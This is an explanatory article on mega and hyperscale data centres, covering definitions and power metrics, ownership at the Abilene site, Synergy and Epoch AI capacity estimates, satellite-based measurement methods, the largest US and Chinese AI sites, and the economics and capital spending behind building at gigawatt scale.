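# Mega data centres run by private firms and security agencies: growth, share of server chip sales, and governance

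## What is a mega data centre, and who runs one?

A mega data centre is a building or cluster of buildings that holds tens of thousands of computers or more, along with the electrical supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Search, email, video and AI chatbots all run in data centres. A few technology firms own or lease most of the largest ones, and intelligence agencies also run some. The term has no official minimum size. In the 2000s people used it for sites with tens of thousands of servers or more. In 2026 the largest sites have about a gigawatt of electrical capacity, enough for a mid-sized city.

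### From a phone to a chip and back

The basic unit is the server, a computer with no screen or keyboard that does work for other computers over a network. Servers sit in tall metal frames called racks, and rows of racks fill a hall. Every server has at least one server CPU (central processing unit), a processor that can run almost any program. A server built for AI also has accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), such as those Nvidia makes, but some operators design their own chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits, Google uses its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, while Meta and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia.

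When someone types a question to a chatbot on a phone, the phone encrypts the text and sends it by radio to a mast. The mobile carrier then passes it along fibre-optic cable to a data centre that may be a thousand kilometres away. There a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic, picks a server with spare capacity. The server's CPU decrypts the message, checks the user's account, fetches the earlier part of the conversation from storage and sends the text to a group of accelerators. A large AI model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so operators split it across several, which exchange intermediate results over very fast links as they produce the answer a word or part of a word at a time. The CPU sends each piece back to the phone and, on most services, saves the exchange to storage. A request to open an email follows much the same route but may not use an accelerator.

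Because accelerators differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. For example, Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the first building at the Abilene site in Texas, which serves OpenAI, holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. It rates them at 127,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per chip.

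### Megawatts, gigawatts and homes

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. A site therefore has two power figures, which people often confuse. Epoch AI defines IT power as the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. Power-usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power.

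In March 2026, when two of the Abilene buildings were running, Epoch AI put their IT power at 206 megawatts (MW) and their total power at 288 MW. The PUE was therefore 288 ÷ 206, or about 1.4, so each watt of computing required another 0.4 watts for cooling, electrical losses and lighting. This ratio uses power capacity, whereas operators usually calculate PUE from a year's energy use, which tends to give a lower number because cooling demand peaks on the hottest days. Across the AI sites that Epoch AI covers, total power is 20–50% above IT power, a PUE of 1.2 to 1.5.

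A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Hiatt, in *Data Center Growth*, a briefing on state policy, says a typical American household uses 0.9 megawatt-hours a month. That averages about 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt supplies roughly 800 homes and one gigawatt roughly 800,000. Hiatt compares a typical AI data centre to 100,000 homes, or about 120 MW. One accelerator in the first Abilene building, with its share of the CPUs, storage and network, uses about 2 kilowatts, more than an average home.

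According to Epoch AI, just under 50 MW could power Albany, New York, while San Diego needs about 1 GW. New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. Comparing data centres with cities in this way overstates the data centres' power use, because the comparisons use capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that.

Figures for the same site can differ because some count only IT power and others count total power. Crusoe (2025), the developer of the Abilene site, puts its eight buildings at 1.2 GW, while Epoch AI lists them at 824 MW. Multiplying 824 MW by a PUE of 1.4 gives 1.15 GW, so Crusoe's figure probably includes cooling and Epoch AI's probably excludes it.

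### A term without a threshold

An early and prominent use of the term came from Intel, then the leading maker of server CPUs. At the company's developer forum in San Francisco on 26 September 2006, its chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, predicted that within a decade "mega data centers with more than a million servers" would host online software. PC Perspective (2006) carried Intel's release, which lists photo-realistic games, real-time video sharing and multimedia search as the uses. Converge Digest's *Intel's Tera-Flop Chips and Future "Mega Data Centers" with Million-Plus Servers* (2006) quotes Rattner saying that the industry would have to "innovate at every level", from processors with many cores to faster links between systems. Intel later forecast how many server chips such sites would buy.

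"Hyperscale" became the standard term. Dell was using it by March 2007, when it opened a division to design servers to order for very large customers. Its press release, reproduced in FindLaw's *Dell Announces Cloud Computing Solution to Address Unique Needs of Hyper-Scale Data* (2007), applies the word to "computing environments" with up to millions of servers and other devices. Dell meant everything a customer ran, wherever it was located, while Rattner had been describing a place.

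That ambiguity remains. IBM (2024) cites a definition from the research firm IDC that counts a *company* as a hyperscaler if it uses at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet (930 square metres) of floor. Data Center Dynamics' *What is a hyperscale data center?* applies the same two thresholds to a single *building* and adds a third, 40 MW of capacity. The three thresholds do not fit together well. Forty megawatts across 5,000 servers is 8 kilowatts each, far more than an ordinary server uses, though about right for one packed with AI accelerators. Forty megawatts in 10,000 square feet would be about twenty times as dense as the first two Abilene buildings, which have 206 MW in 998,000 square feet. In practice, any building with 40 MW of capacity will be far larger than 10,000 square feet, so the power threshold mostly determines which buildings qualify. The 5,000-server threshold is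 also only a two-hundredth of the number Rattner had in mind.

Another approach classifies data centres by the type of operator, regardless of the size of each building. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts the large data centres that hyperscale companies own or lease. A hyperscaler, in this sense, is a firm with a worldwide network of very large data centres, but lists of hyperscalers vary. Data Center Dynamics names Amazon, Meta, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft but leaves out Oracle, which leases the whole of the Abilene site.

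Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. It sets no minimum size.

Loose definitions do more harm in law than in a trade magazine, because legal definitions determine who pays tax and who may build. American states set very different thresholds. Those below come from Hiatt's survey of state rules, which runs to August 2026.

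| State | What the rule concerns | Which sites it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Sales-tax exemption | At least 150,000 sq ft |
| Utah | Large electricity customers | 100 MW |
| Utah | Water planning and reporting | Over 10,000 sq ft and over 75 acre-feet of water a year (about 93 million litres) |
| Florida | Tax treatment | 100 MW or more of critical IT load |
| Illinois | Investment incentive | Any site for the "storage, management, processing of digital data" |
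| Texas | Grid connection costs and emergency power cuts | 75 MW or more |
| New York | One-year pause on new sites | 50 MW |
| Pennsylvania | Disclosure of energy and water use | Over 10 MW |

Utah alone has three definitions, each addressing a different legislative concern. A proposed 120,000-square-foot building that would draw 60 MW from the grid would be too small to qualify for Utah's tax exemption or to count as a large electricity customer there, but it could still fall under the state's water law. New York's pause would cover the same building, but the Texas grid rule would not.

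Florida and Utah both set their thresholds at 100 MW, but Florida counts only IT load, while Utah counts a customer's total electricity demand, which would normally include cooling. At a PUE of 1.4, a site that just met Florida's threshold would need 140 MW from the grid, and one that just met Utah's would have only about 71 MW of IT power.

The names for these sites are still changing. Crusoe calls its sites "AI factories". OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint" on 5 November 2026, two days after American voters backed restrictions on data centres in several local ballots. OpenAI justifies the new name by saying that these sites support lasting jobs and suppliers beyond their own walls. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, disagreed, saying that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI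 wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*).

### Who owns what at Abilene

OpenAI does not own the land or the chips at the Abilene site, and it does not run the building, though news reports usually call the site "OpenAI's data centre".

According to Crusoe (2026), the energy company Lancium owns the land, secures the connection to the electricity grid and manages the supply, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre. Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm that represented Crusoe, negotiated the site's ground lease, a contract that lets one party build on another's land.

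A joint venture between Crusoe, funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl, and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure funded the buildings and leases them out once finished. When Crusoe (2024) announced the first two, it identified the customer, Oracle, only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" on a long lease. According to Baxtel, a directory of data centres, Crusoe leases all eight buildings to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Oracle also owns the chips.

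"Operator" has two meanings at Abilene. Crusoe operates the facility, meaning the power and cooling, and Oracle operates the servers inside it. "Tenant" is also ambiguous. In property law, the tenant is Oracle, which holds the lease. For most questions about AI, though, it is more useful to define the tenant as the organisation whose work runs on the machines, which at Abilene is OpenAI.

A data centre's customer can change quickly while its landowner and developer stay the same. This happened at Abilene in March 2026, when OpenAI said it would not expand there and Microsoft took the two additional buildings that Crusoe was planning next door (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). O'Brien counts ten buildings and 2.1 GW in the combined complex, while Epoch AI's entry for OpenAI's site includes only eight buildings. Neither count is wrong,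 but anyone who adds up data centres from several lists could easily count the same place twice or miss part of it.

Some sites have fewer layers. Google and Meta own many of their buildings as well as the machines inside. In colocation, by contrast, a landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty leases out space and power, and customers install their own servers. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips, often housed in buildings they don't own.

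Outsiders find the tenant harder to identify than the owner of the chips. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 AI sites in its database but a user for only 71, and it labels some of those names as likely or speculative. When Crusoe announced another one-gigawatt site in July 2026, at Childress, Texas, it again did not name the customer, describing it only as "a leading hyperscale technology company".

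### Firms and security agencies

Private firms run most very large data centres, either for their own services or to rent out. Security agencies run others. The best known is the Utah site of the US National Security Agency, which collects and analyses foreign communications. A single government body can own, operate and use such a data centre, and it publishes very little about what is inside.

Private firms and security agencies cannot be told apart by their equipment. Dell's 2007 list of customers for its made-to-order servers included "national government agencies" alongside internet companies, banks and oil producers. More important, it is hard to tell from a data centre's ownership whose work it runs or who can read the results, because agencies no longer need to build everything themselves. They also rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft and other firms, partly in classified cloud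 regions, which are data centres that a commercial provider builds for secret government data and keeps separate from its public network. The provider owns and operates these centres, with a spy agency as its tenant. Governments can also use legal orders to obtain data that a private firm holds for its ordinary customers.

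## How large have these facilities become, and how do outsiders measure them?

Operators rarely publish the size of each data centre, so most public figures come from Synergy Research Group, which covers hyperscalers, and Epoch AI, which covers AI sites. Their lists only partly overlap, because Epoch AI leaves out hyperscalers' sites full of ordinary servers and Synergy may leave out smaller firms' AI sites.

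### The number of hyperscale sites

Synergy Research Group counted 1,360 large data centres run by hyperscale firms at the end of 2025, about a fifth more than the 1,136 it counted a year earlier (*Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, 2025). The count was 1,297 in the third quarter of 2025 (*Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 2025).

The number of sites has risen faster than Synergy expected. Computer Weekly reported an earlier Synergy forecast that the number would grow from 728 at the end of 2021 to 1,200 by the end of 2026. The actual count passed 1,200 between the spring and autumn of 2025, more than a year early. A small part of the rise may come from Synergy now tracking 21 companies, up from 19 at the time of the forecast.

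Counting sites understates the growth, because new sites are bigger than old ones. Between early 2018 and late 2025, the number of sites nearly tripled, while their total capacity, in megawatts of IT load, more than quadrupled. Capacity grew by 36% in the year to August 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). At that rate, it would double in about two years and three months. Synergy forecasts slower growth, but it shortened its expected doubling time from a little under four years in March 2025 to three years by 2026.

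Another 915 hyperscale sites were in planning, construction or fitting-out in August 2026, up from 770 the previous December, though some may never open. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) reports that power shortages and local opposition are holding back many plans, but still forecasts that total US capacity will double in three years.

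### Their share of world capacity

Synergy also estimates hyperscalers' share of the capacity of *all* data centres, including the server rooms that ordinary companies run on their own premises. Shares of capacity can differ considerably from shares of chip purchases. The figures below come from Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025) and its 2026 forecast.

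| Forecast | Hyperscale share at the time | Hyperscale share forecast | On-premise share at the time | On-premise share forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 44% | 61% in 2030 | 34% | 22% in 2030 |
| 2026 | 48% | 67% in 2031 | 32% | 19% in 2031 |

About half of the increase from 61% to 67% comes from looking a year further ahead. The 2025 forecast had the hyperscale share rising by about three percentage points a year, which would have brought it to roughly 64% in 2031. The other three points are an upward revision by Synergy.

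Synergy's forecast for on-premise data centres changed more. In its 2024 forecast, as FutureCIO reported it, the on-premise share would fall by almost three points a year while on-premise capacity stayed about the same. In the 2025 and 2026 forecasts, the share falls by only about two points a year, because companies have started buying AI hardware for their own premises. If hyperscale capacity triples by 2031 and makes up 67% of the total, the total more than doubles, and a 19% on-premise share of that total is over a quarter more on-premise capacity than exists now. Synergy is therefore forecasting that on-premise capacity will grow, but much more slowly than other capacity.

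Hyperscalers own almost 60% of their capacity and lease the rest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 57% of it.

### The largest AI sites

In early November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put it at about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. By early December Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest. The last column of this table shows computing capacity divided by power.

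| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

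New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because its chips do less computing per watt. When it ranked first by power in November, it ranked third by computing capacity, with Colossus 2 first and Abilene second. New Carlisle runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each of the first 500,000 needed about 0.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment, and had 0.6 times the computing capacity of an H100. A chip at Abilene needs about 2 kilowatts and has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, which is roughly two-thirds more computing per watt.

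Power is the better measure for planning an electricity grid, while computing capacity matters more for what AI a site can train or run. Measuring that capacity in H100-equivalents, though, compares only the chips' peak speeds on data sheets, which real workloads never reach.

Several sites should roughly double in size. Epoch AI's November ranking by planned IT power lists Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin first at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico at 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 MW, all planned for 2028. Colossus 2 is fifth, with 1,531 MW planned for 2027.

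Those dates will probably slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites likely to pass 1 GW of *total* power in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Fairwater Atlanta (then called Fayetteville) in March, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later IT figures, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others to get total power, put New Carlisle above 1 GW in late March, Colossus 2 by mid-June and Abilene in November, with Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still below it in December. The article's computing forecast, which expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, was more accurate.

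### How to measure a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a process that starts with a rumour or a news story. For instance, after a report that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers checked free satellite images of the county and noticed a large patch of cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

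Outsiders can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse in a high-resolution image by its rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation. American data centres also normally need a local air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists how many there are and how large. Operators have often bought enough backup to run the whole site, so total generator capacity gives a rough estimate of its peak power. This estimate has become less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now install much less backup.

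Cooling gives a second estimate, because the equipment has to be large enough to remove the heat from the chips. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

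In principle, the same cooling unit can remove twice as much heat as the model predicts, or half as much, depending on how hard the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

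The best estimates start from the number of chips, when somebody discloses it:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 14% covers storage, network equipment and other computers outside the AI servers. When Epoch AI knows only a site's power, it works back from that to computing capacity, assuming that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. Estimates of computing capacity are therefore less certain than those of power at most sites.

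Satellite images cannot show when servers switch on, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

Six separate estimates of total power per building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The researchers settled on 147 MW, or 1.18 GW for all eight buildings.

### New Carlisle, worked through

The cooling method does not work at New Carlisle because Amazon cools the buildings directly with outside air, so there are no large fans to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) instead estimates power from satellite images, regulatory filings and chip data. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. Seven buildings looked finished, and Epoch AI put their IT power at 398 MW, or 57 MW each. Nine more buildings, also at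 57 MW each, brought the estimated total to 910 MW in March 2026.

Buildings 17 and 18 bring New Carlisle's total to 1,037 MW. Their opening date, 19 October, is an estimate based on the age of their roofs, with four extra months allowed for unfinished equipment. The latest satellite image, from 3 June, showed generators or cooling units still under construction around both. If the two buildings had not opened by early November, New Carlisle had only 910 MW at that point, and Colossus 2 was already ahead of it.

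At Epoch AI's usual PUE for hyperscalers, total facility power is 1,037 × 1.2 = 1,244 MW. The uncertainty is much larger than that adjustment. Epoch AI expects the true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The range for Colossus 2, estimated at 946 MW, is about 680 to 1,320 MW, so nobody could be confident which of the two was bigger in November. Trackers have also disagreed about the order. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch AI had New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

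The planned size is easier to check. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the finished site would draw 2.2 GW. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 1,925 MW for planned IT power by 1.2 gives a similar total, 2.3 GW.

### Why the figures for Colossus 2 kept changing

In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI's researchers had counted the site's cooling units and found only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for the 550,000 Nvidia chips the company advertised. The researchers expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

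Better evidence came from SpaceX's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. It describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips using 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 using 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more using over 400 MW. In *Colossus 2* (2026), Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the AI servers alone and adds the usual 14% to get total IT power. This gives 239 MW for the first cluster, 490 MW for the first two and 946 MW for all three.

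The changes in 2026 therefore reflected both corrections and construction. Epoch AI's figure for January is now 239 MW, even lower than its cooling count suggested at the time, presumably because SpaceXAI installed cooling before the chips that would need it. The rise to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June was new capacity. Evidence from outside the company also supports the June figure. The cooling visible on site could handle about 850 MW, and the gas turbines could power about 900 MW.

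In both power and computing, the increase to 1,246 MW by December is almost exactly half of the remaining expansion that Epoch AI had projected for early 2027, so part of that expansion probably opened early.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists corrections to its estimates separately from new construction. At Abilene, a correction on 28 October raised the estimate from 421 to 618 MW, and four days later new capacity raised it to 824 MW. Comparing only the totals would make the site appear to have nearly doubled in a week, although about half of the increase was a correction.

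### Ten months and seven months

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus site opened in August 2024.

The two rates are compatible. Power that doubles every ten months grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, each year. Computing capacity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, so computing per watt at record sites has been improving by about 40% a year, mostly because newer chips do more with the same electricity. That improvement alone would double computing capacity in about two years, and the rest of the growth has come from building bigger sites.

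The seven-month figure comes from a line fitted to only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly shifted their sizes and dates within the likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. If the power trend is right, the gain per watt could be anything from nothing to a factor of 2.2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. That is 2.5 times a year, which is within the same range, so it is unclear whether growth has sped up.

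The trend has held so far. Extending the fitted line to December 2026 gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.475 million. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In June it expected two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record back to the trend then. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

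### Horinger and the Chinese sites

Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is 5.5% if Colossus 2's December figure is used instead.

Size explains only part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. When Cottier made the comparison, Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much power and got about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Together, these differences make a gap of about 14 times. A Huawei site with as much power as Colossus 2 and the same chips as Horinger would have about 40% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

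The researchers had to judge from small signs which buildings were operating. Spinning fans leave coloured smears on a satellite image because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, one building had water vapour above its cooling towers, while another had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so they counted only the first. By May, the second had moving fans and cars parked outside.

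They know less about the chips inside. On 6 November, after changing their view of which chips another Huawei site, Wuhu, held, they cut their estimate of its computing capacity from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 but barely changed their estimate of its power.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese AI site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It should reach 700 MW of IT power in 2027. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site in the same region that would eventually use about a gigawatt.

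Comparing single sites makes China look further behind than comparing total capacity does. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres were Chinese in July 2026. Yet Synergy's figures for the end of 2024 imply that China had about 15% of the world's hyperscale capacity, more than a quarter of what the United States had. Much of China's capacity runs ordinary servers, and Chinese AI chips do less computing per watt, so the gap in AI computing is probably wider than the gap in megawatts. It could still be much narrower than the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2.

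### Where the sites are

The United States had 55% of the world's hyperscale capacity in late 2025, up from 52% three years earlier. Synergy Research Group found in August 2026 that twenty metropolitan areas or states held 60% of the world total, with Northern Virginia and greater Beijing together holding 17%. Fifteen of the twenty were in the United States, up from thirteen two years earlier, and only one, Dublin, was in Europe.

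New sites increasingly go where electricity is available. Capacity in Texas grew by 71% in a year, about twice the world rate, while Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore fell in the ranking because of local constraints. The shift is larger for AI sites. Of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, 15 are in Texas and seven each are in Virginia and Ohio. One of the largest outside the United States and China is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, which had 473 MW of IT power in November.

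### What the lists miss

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 44% in September and about 15% when it launched in November 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79%. The 99 sites in the database together have 15.7 GW of IT power. If the missing sites provide about as much computing capacity per watt, the world's AI data centres have about 34 GW in total, and the confidence interval gives a range of 20 to 52 GW.

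Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites, since the researchers look for the largest first and generally leave out American sites that will have less than about 100 MW. They also leave out most sites that opened before 2024. Some larger sites may be missing too, especially abroad, where permits are harder to find and officials may not publish them.

Government sites are the hardest to count. Synergy's totals cover 21 cloud and internet companies, so they leave out any data centre that a security agency owns. An agency's site could qualify for Epoch AI's database if it had enough AI chips, and its cooling units would be as visible from above as those at any other site. But Epoch AI's researchers usually rely on news stories, permits and company statements to learn where to look and whose chips are inside, and an agency can keep most of those from the public.

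## Why do operators build so large, and who pays?

Large operators pay less for each unit of computing than small ones, keep their servers busier and spread engineering costs over more machines. Most of these savings depend on the size of the firm, not the size of any one site. Firms have two newer reasons to put a gigawatt of computing capacity in one place. AI training needs fast links between many thousands of chips, and few places can supply enough electricity. Construction now costs so much that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft together spent more on it than their businesses brought in.

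### What gets cheaper with size

*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) is the classic account of why operators build so large. The Berkeley computer scientists wanted to explain how firms such as Amazon could rent out computing at a profit. The paper compared two sizes of data centre, using 2006 estimates by the engineer James Hamilton.

| | About 1,000 servers | About 50,000 servers |
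|---|---|---|
| Network capacity, per megabit per second per month | $95 | $13 |
| Storage, per gigabyte per month | $2.20 | $0.40 |
| Servers per administrator | About 140 | Over 1,000 |

The very large site paid roughly a fifth to a seventh as much per unit. Other estimates at the time put the cost advantage at three to five times. If an administrator costs $100,000 a year, staffing costs about $700 per server at the smaller site and less than $100 at the larger one. Software also costs less per server at a larger site, because a program that assigns jobs to servers costs about as much to write for a thousand machines as for a million.

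Electricity then cost 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Idaho, 10 cents in California and 18 cents in Hawaii. A site drawing a steady 100 MW would have saved about $56 million a year by moving from California to Idaho. Sending data over fibre is cheaper than sending electricity over power lines, so operators could build near cheap power and serve customers elsewhere.

Large providers also gain from pooling demand. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that typical servers were busy only 5–20% of the time, because owners buy enough for their busiest hour. Suppose that 100 companies each need 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that their busy times are unrelated. If each company buys enough to cover two standard deviations above its average, it buys 20 servers, and on average half of the 2,000 servers are idle. A provider serving all 100 companies faces an average demand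 of 1,000 servers with a standard deviation of 5 × √100 = 50, because one company's peak often coincides with another's lull. With the same safety margin, it needs 1,100 servers, which are busy 91% of the time.

With 10,000 such customers, the figure rises only to 99%, so a provider gets most of the gain long before it reaches Amazon's size. Real customers also tend to be busy at the same times, such as the weeks before Christmas, which reduces the gain.

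### One building as one computer

The savings above would apply to any big collection of servers. But in *The Datacenter as a Computer* (2009), Luiz André Barroso and Urs Hölzle of Google argued that each of the new sites was a single "warehouse-scale computer", whose parts have to work together to deliver one service. Barroso's shorter *Warehouse-Scale Computing* gives web search as an example. Answering one query can mean processing tens of terabytes of index data, far more than one server can hold. Many servers therefore each search a part of the index and combine their results within a fraction of a second.

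Large sites also need software that keeps working when servers crash, which happens about once an hour if each of 5,000 servers crashes twice a year. This software is expensive to write, which is another reason these services are profitable only when a very large number of people use them.

AI training makes machines depend on each other more than search does. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. An operator typically divides the data for each step among groups of accelerator chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Chips within a group exchange data many times during a step, and all the groups combine their results before starting the next one. A slow link therefore leaves thousands of expensive chips idle.

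Groups of chips can exchange data over longer distances than the chips within a group can. If a model has a trillion numbers of two bytes each, groups at two sites have to swap about 2 terabytes per step. A link of 10 terabits per second would take 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if a step lasts 20 seconds but far too slow if it lasts one. Training at a single site is simpler and faster, but no longer strictly necessary. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for training.

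Running a finished model gives even less reason to concentrate, since each answer needs only a small group of accelerators.

### The case for a thousand flats

Hamilton, whose estimates the Berkeley group used to show the advantages of size, also co-wrote one of the best arguments against very large sites. *On Delivering Embarrassingly Distributed Cloud Services* (Church, Greenberg and Hamilton, 2008) points out that a cloud provider's discounts depend on its total purchases, just as Walmart gets the same prices from its suppliers however it divides its sales among stores.

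One paper compared a data centre for 54,000 servers, drawing 13.5 MW, with 1,125 ordinary flats holding 48 servers each. The data centre would cost over $200 million before any servers went in, while the flats would cost $112.5 million. The owner of the flats would pay retail rates for electricity, $10.6 million a year against $3.5 million for the data centre, but could also rent the flats to people for about $8.1 million. The comparison was an illustration rather than a proposal, meant to show how much a large site spends on transformers, batteries and generators that a home either gets from the power company or does without.

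The serious proposal from Church and colleagues was a network of sites with 1,000 to 10,000 servers each. If one site failed, the others would take over its work, which could be cheaper and more reliable than backing up a single huge site. Smaller sites could also use spare grid capacity, sit closer to users and avoid dependence on one local supplier. The proposal suited services such as email, whose servers seldom need to communicate with each other. Church and colleagues conceded that equipment spread across too many places becomes hard to manage.

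Electricity is probably the most important factor in 2026, and it gives operators reasons both to spread out and to build large. Church and colleagues warned that a site drawing 20 MW from the grid might not get another 20 MW. Colossus 2, the largest AI site, has 1,246 MW of IT power, about 60 times as much, and relies partly on its own gas turbines. But spreading that power over 13.5 MW sites would take 92 of them, each with its own land, permits and grid connection. An operator in a hurry will usually prefer a single site that can supply a gigawatt, if it can find one.

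Distance from users matters much less for AI, because light in fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, while a chatbot may take several seconds to answer. Operators still risk losing a whole site at once, so they pay for backup equipment and spare capacity elsewhere.

### How much the largest firms spend

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on things that last, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on it in 2025, up 66% in a year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a lower Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four firms, up from $31 billion a decade earlier.

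Much of the difference probably comes from finance leases, long contracts that amount to buying equipment on credit. Platformonomics includes these leases, which came to $29 billion for Microsoft alone. Both totals also include spending on things other than data centres. About $38 billion of Amazon's spending went on warehouses, lorries, satellites and other things outside its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

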